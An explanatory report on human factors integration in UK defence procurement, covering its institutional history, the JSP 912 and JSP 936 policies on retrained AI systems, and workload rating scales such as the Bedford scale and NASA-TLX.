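# Human factors integration in UK defence and the evaluation of human-machine teams

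## The people, institutions and basic terms

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape their equipment and work. In Britain, the armed forces have funded much of the research, and many of the early problems came from aviation, where a pilot who misreads a dial may have very little time to notice the mistake. Since the Second World War, British military scientists have measured how fast pilots read instruments, how tired they get, how hard they find a task and how well they know what is going on around them. From the late 1980s, some of these scientists also asked whether a computer could serve as a member of the crew. Work on that question is now called human-machine teaming.

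The altimeter is an example of the older kind of problem. Pilots used to read their height from three pointers on a single dial, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and a pilot who confused two of them could be thousands of feet lower than he thought. John Ernsting, a former commandant of the RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine, where much of this research took place, recalls numerous reports of such misreadings in *Journal 43 Seminar Aviation Medicine*, some of them fatal. A national committee began work on a replacement in 1959. John Rolfe, a researcher at the Institute, first confirmed in the laboratory that people made a significant number of errors with the three pointers. The committee then settled on a display that gave the height in digits, beside a single pointer that turned once every 1,000 feet. Rolfe tested how quickly and accurately people could read the old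 and new displays, and the errors disappeared with the new one. Trials in simulators and in Vanguard and Comet airliners confirmed the result, and both the services and the airlines adopted the instrument.

Rolfe had two advantages that later researchers would lack. First, an aircraft has a true altitude, so he could count every wrong reading as an error. Researchers studying how hard a pilot is thinking, or how far a pilot should trust an adviser, have no true value to compare against. Second, an altimeter behaves the same way in service as in the laboratory, so what he learned about one applied to every other of the same design. Some machines now change after they are tested.

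Human factors integration (HFI) is the Ministry of Defence process for handling all people-related matters when it specifies, buys and accepts equipment. It is narrower than the science of human factors, and Anthony and Boardman, in *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a set of slides from the ministry's own HFI team, listed confusion between the two among HFI's current problems. They reduced the process to the question of whether particular people, with particular equipment and training, can do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions. Those conditions can include fatigue, hunger, stress and fear, according to *JSP912 Part 1*, the ministry's policy document for HFI.

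### From Farnborough to Dstl

The Institute grew out of a wartime physiology laboratory at Farnborough in Hampshire. It opened on 30 April 1945 with seven RAF medical officers and four civilian scientists, and by the late 1960s it employed 240 people. Most of them studied the body, working on oxygen supply, acceleration, cold and ejection seats. Graduate psychologists began to arrive in 1949 and worked on the design of instruments, warnings and radar displays.

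One of the Institute's early studies is directly relevant to the scales that came later. In 1954 Geoffrey Melvill Jones, a squadron leader, studied fatigue among crews who flew long maritime patrols in Shackleton aircraft. According to Ernsting, the crews' own ratings of their tiredness were a better guide than any of the biochemical indicators that Melvill Jones measured. Asking the operator has been a standard method ever since, and it is cheap. But the biochemical indicators available in 1954 may have been poor measures of fatigue. People can also feel tiredness, so the study doesn't show that they can report equally well on what they failed to notice.

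The Institute used heart-rate recordings and confidential reports as well as ratings. In 1965 a joint team with the Ministry of Aviation recorded the heart rates of captains on scheduled transatlantic Boeing 707 flights and found them a useful indicator of stress. From 1982 the Institute also ran a confidential scheme through which airline crews could report their own mistakes, because they rarely did so under the mandatory system unless disclosure was unavoidable or carried no punishment. About 400 reports came in over the first two years. The scheme could pick up events that a simulator trial is unlikely to produce. One captain, for example, reported waking up in mid-Atlantic to find the rest of the crew asleep.

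The government reorganised defence research several times in the 1990s. On 1 April 1991 the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the Institute's much larger neighbour at Farnborough, became part of the new Defence Research Agency (Rood, 2020). The Institute came to an end on 1 April 1994. One part joined the agency, while the rest became the RAF School of Aviation Medicine and kept the teaching, the centrifuge and the trials aircraft (Farnborough Centrifuge, *The RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine*). In July 1994 Jonathan Aitken, then a defence minister, told Parliament that he had endorsed a decision to put all the ministry's human factors research under the agency's chief executive. He listed the Institute among the parts that went into a new Centre for Human Sciences (Hansard, 1994).

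Aitken's answer also announced that human factors research would move into the agency's trading fund by April 1996, after which customers would decide what research to buy. Aitken expected strong demand. But a psychologist with an idea for a better scale would now need a customer to pay for it, and defence customers tend to have a particular aircraft or ship in mind.

In 1995 the agency became part of a larger body, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA). On 1 July 2001 (Dstl, 2025), the government split DERA into the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which stayed inside the ministry, and QinetiQ, which became a company. Lewis Moonie, another defence minister, said the principle was that the ministry kept the work it could not easily transfer to the private sector and QinetiQ got the rest (Hansard, 2002). Lord Bach told the House of Lords that around 75 per cent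 of DERA's staff and assets went to QinetiQ (Hansard, 2003).

### Research by contract

After the split, the ministry began to buy more of its research from consortia of companies and universities, called defence technology centres, which it funded jointly with their members. One of these was the Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre. Reporting its launch in *Flight International*, Penney put the contract at around £8 million over three years, with an option for three more. Aerosystems International, a company in Yeovil, led the consortium. The other members were Lockheed Martin UK Integrated Systems, the missile maker MBDA, the software house SEA, VP Defence, and the universities of Birmingham, Brunel and Cranfield. The centre's staff worked at their employers' sites, with no central building, and shared results over a network. The University of Birmingham's project entries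 list its first phase, *DTC*, as running from April 2003 to March 2006, and its second, *DTC2*, as ending in April 2009.

A study by members of the centre gives some idea of its work and how it thought about machines. In *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties*, Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009) observed staff training exercises at the Army's Land Warfare Centre in Warminster. Officers in a battlegroup command post planned against a simulated enemy force while analysts transcribed the audio and video and interviewed key people. The team combined seven existing methods to map the tasks, communications and information in use across the post. The maps include objects as well as people, so when a display updates the position of an enemy unit, the information held in the command post changes even if no officer has looked up or spoken to another.

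This way of counting team members is broad enough to include a map display, and its advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a machine is clever enough to qualify. Walker and colleagues stress that the method is descriptive, in that it records what happened in a given exercise. If one of the machines in the post later began to behave differently, somebody would have to return to Warminster and observe again.

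Dstl put the next round of work under a single managing contractor. In June 2012 BAE Systems announced in *Investing in human capability* (2012) that its Yeovil office would run the Defence Human Capability Science & Technology Centre for four years. HFI was now one of several themes, alongside training, health, personnel and "influence and stabilisation". In March 2018 Dstl advertised a bigger contract, to manage its human, social and behavioural research. Contracts Finder (2018), the government's tender site, lists its value as £122.4 million. BAE Systems won again, as the trade body ADS Group reported in *BAE Systems awarded Dstl science research contract* (2019). The award was for four years, but Dstl had allowed for up to seven in *Multi million pound funding available for Human and Social Sciences Research*, which would extend a contract starting in 2019 to 2026.

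One of the six themes of that contract was "humans in systems". Its first topics were human-centred design, the through-life cost-effectiveness of equipment, and new interfaces between people and machines; none of them named artificial intelligence. By March 2026 Dstl had a research stream called People Implications of AI, and Dstl (2026) described a trial whose results would go to it. In the trial, an AI system imitated the reasoning of a lead medic whose way of making decisions either matched the participant's own or did not. Participants reviewed the system's responses and decided whether they would trust this "medic" enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This design removes any prejudice for or against machines, which is useful for studying the effect of shared values, but it also means the trial can't measure how willing participants would have been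 to delegate to something they knew was a machine.

Robert M. Taylor worked through most of these reorganisations. At the Institute, around 1990, he developed rating scales for aircrew, including SART, on which pilots score their own awareness of a situation. In the same period, he and other British, American and German researchers discussed the computer as a possible crew member. Around 2000 he worked on the Cognitive Cockpit, a DERA project for computer assistance that varied with the state of the pilot and the mission. His later work, at Dstl, included trials of human-machine teams in 2018. Taylor therefore helped develop both the measures and the idea of the machine teammate to which researchers later applied them. Agreement between two scales developed by the same people is weaker evidence for either scale than agreement between scales developed independently.

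### Four kinds of machine partner

Human-machine teaming, which many authors call human-autonomy teaming, means designing people and machines to work interdependently on a shared task, so that what each does affects what the other needs to do next. A pilot and an altimeter are not a team in this sense, because nothing the altimeter does depends on the pilot. A machine can be a "partner" without having intentions or a mind, since the word describes only its place in the work. The term "human-machine teaming" covers very different machines, and the differences matter a great deal for testing.

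Fixed automation is a machine function whose response to each input is specified in advance and does not change in use. The auditory warnings in the Tornado strike aircraft are an example: a given fault sets off a given sound. Even something this simple can go wrong for the user. In the 1970s Roger Green, at the Institute, studied the warnings proposed for the Tornado and, as Ernsting reports, showed that their sheer number could confuse crews and lead them to respond incorrectly. But Green could at least work from a complete list. A tester can play every warning to a pilot and see what the pilot does, and the warnings will be the same next year. (Strictly, a warning system is hardly a teammate at all. It belongs here as the baseline, the sort of machine for which the older methods grew up.)

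A rule-based adaptive aid changes how much help it gives during a task, following rules that people wrote and inspected beforehand. The military example is the Cognitive Cockpit, in which the pilot agreed in advance which tasks the computer could take over and on what terms. In flight, the help varied with estimates of the pilot's condition and the tactical situation. An engineer can read the rules, but their effect with a live pilot is harder to foresee because the aid and the pilot's workload affect each other. A high workload brings in more help, which lowers the workload, and the aid may then withdraw the help. A workload score taken at the end of such a flight reflects the combined effects of the pilot, the mission and the aid, and separating them takes a careful experiment.

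Other machines, called learned partners, get their behaviour from training on data or experience. Some of them are frozen before use. One example is an image-recognition program that marks possible vehicles in drone video. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numerical settings (its weights) until its answers are mostly right, and then lock the weights and issue it to units. Like the altimeter, it normally responds the same way to the same input, so a given frame of video will normally produce the same mark. But it has no written specification of how it should respond to a tank under snow or a tractor at dusk. Testers can only try samples and hope that they resemble the battlefield, and operators form an impression of when the program is reliable from the cases they happen to have seen.

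The last kind of partner keeps learning in service or changes its behaviour with its context. An assistant built on a large language model, which helps headquarters staff draft plans, could do either. Its supplier might retrain it every few weeks on officers' corrections. Or its weights might stay fixed, while its answers still depend on the orders, reports and earlier exchanges that staff had fed into it that day. The second case is easy to overlook because the model itself has not changed, but the effect on users can be similar. The assistant may respond quite differently in the third week of an operation than it did in training, without anyone having decided that it should. A trial of such a system measures the team at one moment, and someone would still have to find out how long the result stays valid.

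British defence scientists built scales to measure workload, awareness, trust and teamwork, mostly for pilots and for machines whose behaviour stayed the same. The main questions are whether these scales still work when the machine adapts or has learned its behaviour, what they miss where they fall short, and how strong the evidence is either way.

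## Human factors integration as a way of buying equipment

The Ministry of Defence has to turn what its scientists know about people into equipment that works. It does this mainly when it is buying something, through a procedure called HFI. The current guidance, *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), is a Joint Service Publication, which means it applies to the Navy, the Army and the RAF. It defines HFI as a management activity in which staff find the "people-related considerations" in a project, keep track of them and deal with them systematically. These are mostly risks and problems, but they can also be assumptions, dependencies and opportunities.

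An HFI manager keeps the list of people-related risks, finds an owner for each, and makes sure that the supplier produces evidence about them before the ministry accepts the equipment. The manager can do this well without running an experiment or designing a screen. Human factors researchers supply the knowledge, such as how long a person can watch a video feed before starting to miss things, and engineers apply it to a design. Usability testing, in which a sample of users try out tasks with a product, is one source of the supplier's evidence, but it leaves a good deal out. For example, a control station might do very well in a usability test with three operators and still be a bad purchase because the RAF can spare only two for each shift.

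In *Shaping the Successful Implementation of Human Factors Integration*, three BAE Systems engineers, Harmer, Evans and Wilkinson (2000), made the same distinction from the supplier's side. They called HFI an integration activity rather than a discipline. They thought its name had done it harm because people assumed that specialists in screens and controls should run it, when on some projects the engineers who planned maintenance and supply were better placed to do so. They considered the older American name, MANPRINT, arguably more appropriate.

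### From MANPRINT to JSP 912

The US Army introduced MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration) in the 1980s to give soldiers' needs and abilities a fixed place in procurement, and the British Army adopted it late in the same decade. Harmer and colleagues list two reasons: a shortage of recruits, with the British Army about 6,000 people short when they wrote, and the cost of existing personnel, which took up roughly the same share of the defence budget as systems and equipment. The ministry had also lost its immunity from health and safety law in the mid-1980s. Comfort was a small part of the motive. Britain adopted the American objectives almost unchanged but applied them to all three services, while MANPRINT remained mostly an Army programme.

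Two published accounts of HFI's early dates can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Anthony and Boardman say the ministry and industry founded a joint HFI working group in 1989. Harmer and colleagues say the ministry introduced the term in 1993 and made HFI compulsory on all defence acquisition projects in 1997. Anthony and Boardman also say the three-service programme of the late 1980s began as MANPRINT and was only later called HFI, so they probably used the later name for the 1989 group.

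An obligation on officials does not bind suppliers, but the ministry can bind them by writing Defence Standards into their contracts. The first standard for human factors, Def Stan 00-25, appeared in 1983 in twelve parts and advised "designers of equipment". A second issue followed in 1992, and in 2004 the ministry restructured the standard and changed "equipment" in the title to "systems". Def Stan 00-250 replaced it, opening with the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors for Designers of Systems Part 1 Overarching People-Related Requirements* (2008). By then the standard ran to more than a thousand pages. According to Anthony and Boardman, the ministry's documents on the subject conflicted with one another, and none set out a common process.

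Def Stan 00-251 took over in February 2016. The Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 0* (2016) applies the standard's requirements to every defence contract with a human element in the wider system, whatever the contract's size or length, though the two parties can agree to adapt how the supplier shows compliance. The second issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), came out on 14 December 2021 and has only 90 pages, with the finer detail in separate technical guides. It was still current in December 2025.

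JSP 912, the policy for the ministry's own staff, dates from 2010. Two versions are numbered 2.0, one from 2013 and one from November 2021, so it is safer to identify versions by date. Version 3.0 is from March 2024. The ministry promises a review every two years, but in April 2026 its web page for the policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), showed no update after 3 May 2024.

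### Buying a drone control station

Suppose the RAF wants a new ground station where crews will fly surveillance drones and search the video for vehicles. The station includes an image-recognition program that puts a box around anything it classes as a vehicle. The Ministry of Defence divides human factors integration (HFI) into six stages, from defining the need to collecting feedback in service, and sorts the people-related questions into five domains.

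For the station, the personnel domain covers how many operators and maintainers it will need, and whether the RAF has them. Training covers what they must learn. Human factors engineering deals with the screens, controls, seating and the division of work between operator and machine. System safety and health hazards would include a collision caused by a misread display as well as eye strain on a night shift. The organisational and social domain takes in the chain of command, such as who may act on a vehicle report. (Harmer and colleagues counted six domains in 2000 and Anthony and Boardman seven. The ministry has since merged some of them, though the glossary of the 2024 guidance still refers to seven.)

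In the first stage, the front-line command names an officer as its "HFI Focus". This is rarely a full-time job, and the minimum qualification is an "awareness" of HFI. The officer searches accident and near-miss databases for problems with the old control station and notes its good features, because keeping them saves retraining. The officer then helps write the user requirements, which state what the force needs to be able to do, and begins a description of the people who will operate and maintain the new station.

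A second HFI Focus, in the ministry's project team, takes over for the next stage and runs an early human factors analysis, the only analysis that every project must do. It is usually a workshop where operators, maintainers, trainers and engineers go through the domains, list what could go wrong and score each risk for probability and impact. Someone at the station's workshop might point out that crews will have to watch two drones at once during a handover. That risk goes into a register with an owner and a plan, and may lead to a fuller study of the operators' tasks or a prediction of their workload.

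The project team then writes system requirements, which describe properties of the station itself. It can start from the generic ones in Def Stan 00-251. Anthony and Boardman reproduce several. The one numbered HFSR-1.4 is about mental abilities:

> "The System shall accommodate the cognitive capabilities of the specified user population."

Nobody could test a control station against that sentence, and the ministry concedes that its generic requirements can't be measured until a project adapts them. Anthony and Boardman give a ban on "excessive workload" as an example of a bad requirement. They prefer requirements that name a task, a time and conditions. With invented figures, the requirement for the drone station might become: an operator who has passed the standard course shall find a reported vehicle in the video and send its position within 60 seconds, at night, while watching two drones,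 in nine attempts out of ten. The project team must also agree who owns the requirement, how important it is, what the minimum and target scores are, and how the supplier will prove compliance.

This is a clear improvement, but the contract now measures time, while the original worry was about mental effort. An operator who takes 55 seconds passes whether they have no spare attention or enough to chat. To tell these cases apart, the team would need a workload scale with an agreed threshold, and would have to persuade the supplier to accept an operator's rating as grounds for failing the station.

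Trade-offs arise throughout a project. A bidder might propose that, thanks to the vehicle-marking program, one operator could watch two drones for a whole shift. The RAF would need fewer operators, but it would have to train them to notice what the program misses, work out what happens if the program fails at a busy moment, and decide who is responsible for a box that nobody checked. HFI staff take such trade-offs to working groups where the other interests are represented. If the design ends up excluding some users, the ministry has to change whom it selects. Anthony and Boardman admit that the bargaining is lopsided in practice, because HFI's founders meant the domains to be traded against each other, but most trades are against equipment. Late in a project, usability problems themselves become something to bargain with, because the requirements are best understood just when there is no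 room left to change them.

Bidders submit an HFI plan and a statement of compliance with each requirement, and the project team can ask Dstl or an outside contractor to check whether the claims are achievable. The winner then builds models and prototypes for representative users to try. If the vehicle-marking program is a commercial product, much of this process does not apply because the design is already finished. The supplier may have no design data to share, so the team may have to measure what it needs on the delivered product.

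In the fifth stage the supplier runs the formal tests while the ministry observes. The project team's HFI Focus checks the test specifications beforehand, watches the tests and reads the reports to see whether they are fair. The supplier enters evidence against every requirement in a large matrix. If operators completed the vehicle task in only eight attempts out of ten, the supplier has to quantify and justify the shortfall, and the ministry decides whether to accept it. Meanwhile the engineers progressively freeze the design and put it under version control, so that any further change needs formal approval.

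Acceptance therefore means that people like the intended users, with the intended training, reached the agreed scores with one version of the station under the test conditions, or that the ministry knowingly accepted less. For an altimeter or a fixed set of warnings, that is nearly all anyone needs.

### Retraining after acceptance

Say the station enters service in summer. In December crews complain that the program misses vehicles under snow, and the supplier retrains it on winter video. The new version finds many more of them, but it also puts boxes around farm machinery, which the old version did not mark. The screen looks the same, and the operators have received no new training. Some of them had learned from the old version that a box near a farm track almost always meant a truck, which may no longer be true.

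Much of the acceptance evidence still holds with the new program, because the seats still fit, the radio still works and the shift pattern is unchanged. But the result for finding a vehicle within 60 seconds came from operators using the old program, and the new program's accuracy alone can't show whether they will now be faster or slower. More correct boxes should help, but more false ones take time to dismiss, and operators may learn to dismiss correct ones too.

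Under JSP 912, the Ministry of Defence's guidance, staff should assess any change to a system in service for its effects across all the domains. If a modification is "significant", they repeat the earlier stages on a smaller scale, possibly all the way from requirements to acceptance, and revisit the human factors part of the safety case. This would catch the problem with the retrained program if it were applied, but the guidance sets no threshold for "significant". Retraining can be easier to miss than a new radar or an extra seat, because those require somebody to issue a drawing and order parts, while a retrained program can arrive as a file of new numbers. The guidance mentions automation and autonomy but not AI, and it uses "training" only for people.

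Def Stan 00-251 does not fill the gap. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in a footnote to its newer AI policy, *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), that JSP 912, the standard and the technical guides do not specifically address AI technologies. The ministry also wrote the current standard around a contract between a buyer and a supplier during an acquisition. A model may keep changing long after the acquisition, and the company that changes it may be a subcontractor's supplier.

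JSP 936 addresses change much more directly. It dates from November 2024 and covers defence projects that use AI, with exceptions such as ordinary office tools where the risk is low. It uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Projects that develop or acquire military capability must still use the HFI process, and the AI rules apply in addition. Users must take part in testing, explicitly including tests after software updates and after an AI system has been retrained.

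When a model changes, the testers must check its old behaviour as well as its new behaviour. This is called regression testing, and it is also used for ordinary software. It is meant to catch faults such as "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses an old ability while acquiring a new one. For the winter version of the vehicle program, testers would have to check that it still worked in July. Once the system is in use, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings to make sure that it stays inside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. If the wider system allows the AI to keep learning in service, the project's plans should explain how staff will control that learning and keep their confidence in the result.

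In one paragraph, the ministry encourages project teams to consider "collaborative training", in which people and an AI learn from each other's behaviour. Where teams train this way, someone must assure the overall behaviour of each one, case by case. If twenty drone crews each had a program that adapted to them, the ministry would have twenty different teams to assure, and a trial with four of them would not be enough to assure the other sixteen. The ministry does not explain how to do this.

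The obligation to involve users is similarly open. A project can involve users in testing by having one operator look at the new boxes for an afternoon or by having twelve crews fly full simulated missions. JSP 936 does not specify a minimum number of users, how large a change in the model calls for a new trial with crews, or which measures of workload, awareness, trust or teamwork the team has to repeat. Regression tests on a model are cheap because a computer can run them overnight on stored video. Trials with people are expensive, so a project short of money can probably satisfy the wording with many regression tests and very few trials with people.

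The policy obliges staff to monitor the AI's performance, but this can miss a decline in the team's performance. If operators gradually stop checking the vehicle program's boxes, the team gets worse even though the program is as accurate as before. The ministry rightly recommends that projects identify how much influence an AI has on an operator's decisions and include it in the system's risk analysis, but it does not require anybody to measure that influence again later. The answers of an assistant built on a language model can also shift without any retraining, so there may be no update to trigger new tests.

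Some of the missing detail may exist but not be public. The ministry planned a second part of JSP 936 with guidance on how to comply, but the project that runs the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool made with Dstl, noted in 2025 that this part was not available to the general public. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, other ministry guidance, known as the AIPH, requires developers to consider human factors as well as technical performance, and has people from user groups help to test a system alongside technical staff. These requirements are consistent with JSP 936 but do not set a threshold for re-testing.

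The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 in many ways an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development, so it does not necessarily describe present practice. Projects may also depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. In a later report on its responsible AI officers, the ministry still called JSP 936 the principal policy framework for adopting AI.

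### HFI over a system's whole life

A defender of HFI could reply that none of this needs a new idea, because HFI was always meant to continue after acceptance. Harmer and colleagues wrote in 2000 that it covered a system's entire life-cycle and that its main aim was the most cost-effective service over a lifetime. The policy half of the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021) extended HFI to upgrades of existing items and applied it throughout the life of a capability. On this view, a retrained model is an upgrade. The ministry also expects acceptance tests to miss things, and warns in the 2024 guidance that entry into service will be a much greater test than any before it.

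The rules do allow for HFI on a machine that changes, but they are a weaker guide to what happens in practice. In 2016, the first problem on Anthony and Boardman's list was that people generally applied HFI only in procurement. They also noted that goodwill and funding decline over the course of a programme. Practice may have improved since then, but the Ministry of Defence still described the same decline in 2024. After acceptance, the HFI Focus is usually someone with several other jobs. The team that looks after the system in service may have no qualified HFI specialist and may need to bring one in. The central policy team only has the resources to help with an initial consultation.

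Those arrangements are tolerable for a ship that gets a major refit every ten years, but they fit badly with software that changes every month. If the station's acceptance trial took twelve crews two days each, or 24 crew-days, repeating it for each monthly version would take 288 crew-days a year. That is more than one crew's entire working year, and the results for one version would barely be ready before the next arrived. The ministry could ask for fewer updates, but crews would then spend the winter with a program that cannot detect vehicles under snow.

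The existing rules allow a cheaper arrangement if the project team thinks of it early enough. Every system requirement already needs an agreed means of proving compliance, and the team can make that a repeated test. The contract for the drone station could require the supplier to run each new version on a fixed library of video and report where its boxes differ from those of the accepted version. A version with only small differences would be accepted without a trial. Larger differences would trigger a short trial with a few crews on the 60-second task, and a change in the job itself, such as a third drone per operator, would require a full trial. The Ministry of Defence would need to keep the old version for comparison and have rights to the test data, which is one reason why it recommends in JSP 936 that contracts settle the ownership of data, models and tests.

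The thresholds in such a contract would be guesses at first, because the size of a change in the boxes may not match its effect on operators. Even a small change could matter a great deal to an operator who relies on one particular behaviour of the program. To set the thresholds properly, the project team would have to know which measurements of the crew show that a model has changed in a way that matters, and JSP 912 leaves the choice of measurements to the specialists.

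## Mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. The drone station's 60-second requirement does not measure it. Researchers agree that workload matters but have never settled on a definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 68 definitions.

If workload is a share of capacity, it depends on the person as well as the task. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, compare it with lifting a box, which weighs the same for everybody but is harder for an unfit person to lift. Similarly, dividing 2,315 by 423 is more complex than subtracting 2 from 5 for everyone, but the capacity it takes depends on the person's training and on whether they slept the night before.

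Workload also differs from effort, performance and stress, though they all affect one another. Effort is what the person puts in, and it is partly a choice. A tired operator can try harder and still find vehicles in time, so performance holds steady while workload rises. Another may settle for an acceptable result, which takes less capacity. Stress is a reaction to pressure or danger, and can be high when there is almost nothing to do, as when a crew is waiting to learn whether the undercarriage has locked. In practice the terms overlap. Roscoe (1987), in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*, defined a pilot's workload as the effort needed to meet the perceived demands of a flight task, and said that more than 80 per cent of pilots understood it this way.

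### Ratings, secondary tasks and bodily signals

The easiest way to measure workload is to ask operators to rate it. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland thought that such ratings might come closer than any other method to capturing the essence of workload, but they also listed reasons for caution. People rarely rate how hard they are working, and new impressions soon replace earlier ones. A single rating after a 40-minute mission can't show whether the workload was steady or was very high for five minutes and low for the rest.

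A secondary task measures workload without relying on opinion. The researcher adds a minor, low-priority task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and times the responses. In an invented example, an operator might respond in 0.4 seconds with no other work, in 0.6 seconds while watching one drone and in 1.1 seconds while watching two. Slower responses indicate that the main task leaves less spare capacity. The method works only if the operator puts the main task first, and the secondary task adds some load of its own. The choice of secondary task also matters. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues trace to the psychologist Christopher Wickens, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, which is why drivers find it easier to listen to directions than to read them. An operator whose eyes are fully occupied might therefore still respond promptly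 to a tone.

Bodily signals need no response from the operator, so a computer can read them in flight and adjust its help to the pilot's state. Roscoe recorded heart rate through two disposable electrodes on the pilot's chest. He took it as a sign of arousal, the body's state of readiness, which tends to follow the demands a pilot perceives. A more regular heartbeat can also indicate mental load, though he considered none of the methods for scoring it reliable. Heart rate also rises with physical effort and in tight turns, and it is hard to use it to distinguish workload from stress. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists heartbeat analysis and stress hormones in blood, saliva or urine as measures of stress that may also indicate workload.

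### The Bedford scale

The best-known British workload rating scale came from the Royal Aircraft (later Aerospace) Establishment's airfield at Bedford, where Alan Roscoe and his colleague Ellis studied workload in flight. Test pilots there first described their workload in their own words while researchers recorded their heart rates. They soon saw that they needed a scale, and after much trial and error the pilots and researchers developed one with ten points. They borrowed its layout from the Cooper-Harper scale, an American scale for rating aircraft handling, which the pilots already knew and which some people had mistakenly used for workload. Trials of the Harrier's "ski-jump" take-off and of landings in very poor visibility used the new scale.

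The pilot first judges whether it was possible to complete the task. If it was, the pilot decides whether the workload was tolerable and then whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers lead to a group of ratings, and the pilot picks the rating that fits best.

| Pilot's decision | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 1 | Insignificant workload |
| | 2 | Low workload |
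| | 3 | Enough spare capacity for all desirable extra tasks |
| Tolerable, but too high to be satisfactory | 4 | Too little spare capacity to attend to extra tasks easily |
| | 5 | Extra tasks get less attention than they should |
| | 6 | Extra tasks get little attention |
| Possible, but not tolerable | 7 | Very little spare capacity, though the pilot can clearly keep up the effort |
| | 8 | Almost no spare capacity, and keeping up the effort is difficult |
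| | 9 | No spare capacity, and serious doubt about keeping up the effort |
| Impossible to complete | 10 | The pilot gave up the task |

The idea of spare capacity makes the scale easy for pilots to use, but someone must first define the main task. In Roscoe's example, this is a five-minute instrument approach and landing in a twin-engined airliner. Both pilots give ratings at 3,000, 1,000 and 100 feet, and as the aircraft slows to 60 knots on the runway. An observer on the flight deck also rates each pilot. The researchers compare each rating with the pilot's average heart rate over the same period. Pilots may use half points within a group, and Roscoe eventually allowed 3½ as well because they had so much trouble choosing between 3 and 4.

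Roscoe acknowledged several limits. The steps on the rating scale are not equal in size, so averages need care. One pilot's rating of 5 is not comparable with another's, and in about one pilot in five the ratings and heart rate agreed poorly. The most important limit for work with a machine partner is that he found ratings and heart rates less useful when pilots were only monitoring. He found the method most valuable when the pilot was flying by hand or expected to take over at short notice.

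### NASA-TLX

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. They defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They had noticed that people mean different things by the word, so one person's rating might reflect time pressure and another's the effort they made. They therefore used six subscales instead of a single question, and had each person judge which had mattered most in the task.

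The person first rates each subscale on a line, which the researcher converts to a number from 0 to 100. The person then goes through all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a subscale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. With invented figures, a drone operator's form might look like this:

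| Subscale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
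| Effort | How hard the operator had to work for that result | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, irritated or stressed, as opposed to content | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | | 15 | 900 |

The weighted score is 900 divided by 15, or 60. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and use the raw TLX, the plain average of the six ratings, which is about 47 here.

Hart and Staveland tested the scale on six men who each performed thirteen laboratory tasks. Together, the six ratings accounted for 78 to 90 per cent of the variation in the men's overall workload ratings, depending on the kind of task. When the researchers changed the pace of a task in which the men supervised an automatic system, average scores ranged from 47 to 73. In a separate study, people who rated the same tasks again four weeks later gave similar ratings (a correlation of 0.83). These are good results, but they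 mostly compare people's opinions with other opinions from the same people because, as Hart and Staveland acknowledged, there is no objective standard for workload.

Some evidence from military flying suggests that the ratings follow real differences in load. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris had operational F/A-18C fighter pilots fly instrument approaches of varying difficulty in a simulator. NASA-TLX, a modified Cooper-Harper scale and the time between heartbeats each distinguished most of the conditions.

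### De Winter's criticism

The success of NASA-TLX has become a subject of dispute. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, searched Google Scholar for mentions of 22 workload questionnaires. NASA-TLX rose from 49 results for 1985–88 to 2,966 for 2009–12, while a rival, SWAT, rose from 100 to 219. De Winter thought the most likely explanation was a "Matthew effect", in which researchers chose NASA-TLX because other researchers had. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 per cent of the 2024 papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, still used it.

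De Winter's evidence for this explanation was that faults known since 1986 had never been corrected. NASA distributed two versions with different labels at the ends of the lines. The performance line runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, and some people mark it the wrong way round. Researchers still make their own changes. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used a form with seven points on each line for an experiment on human-machine teaming, and its question about success runs from "very low" to "very high". Unless researchers reverse that answer before adding up the score, an operator who did well will appear to have had a higher workload.

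Researchers also dispute the weights. Babaei and colleagues point out that anyone who answers the 15 pairs consistently must give the top subscale a third of the total weight and the bottom one nothing, whatever their real importance. They recommend the raw version. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure because the weighted and raw averages can differ greatly in particular cases, as they do for the invented drone operator.

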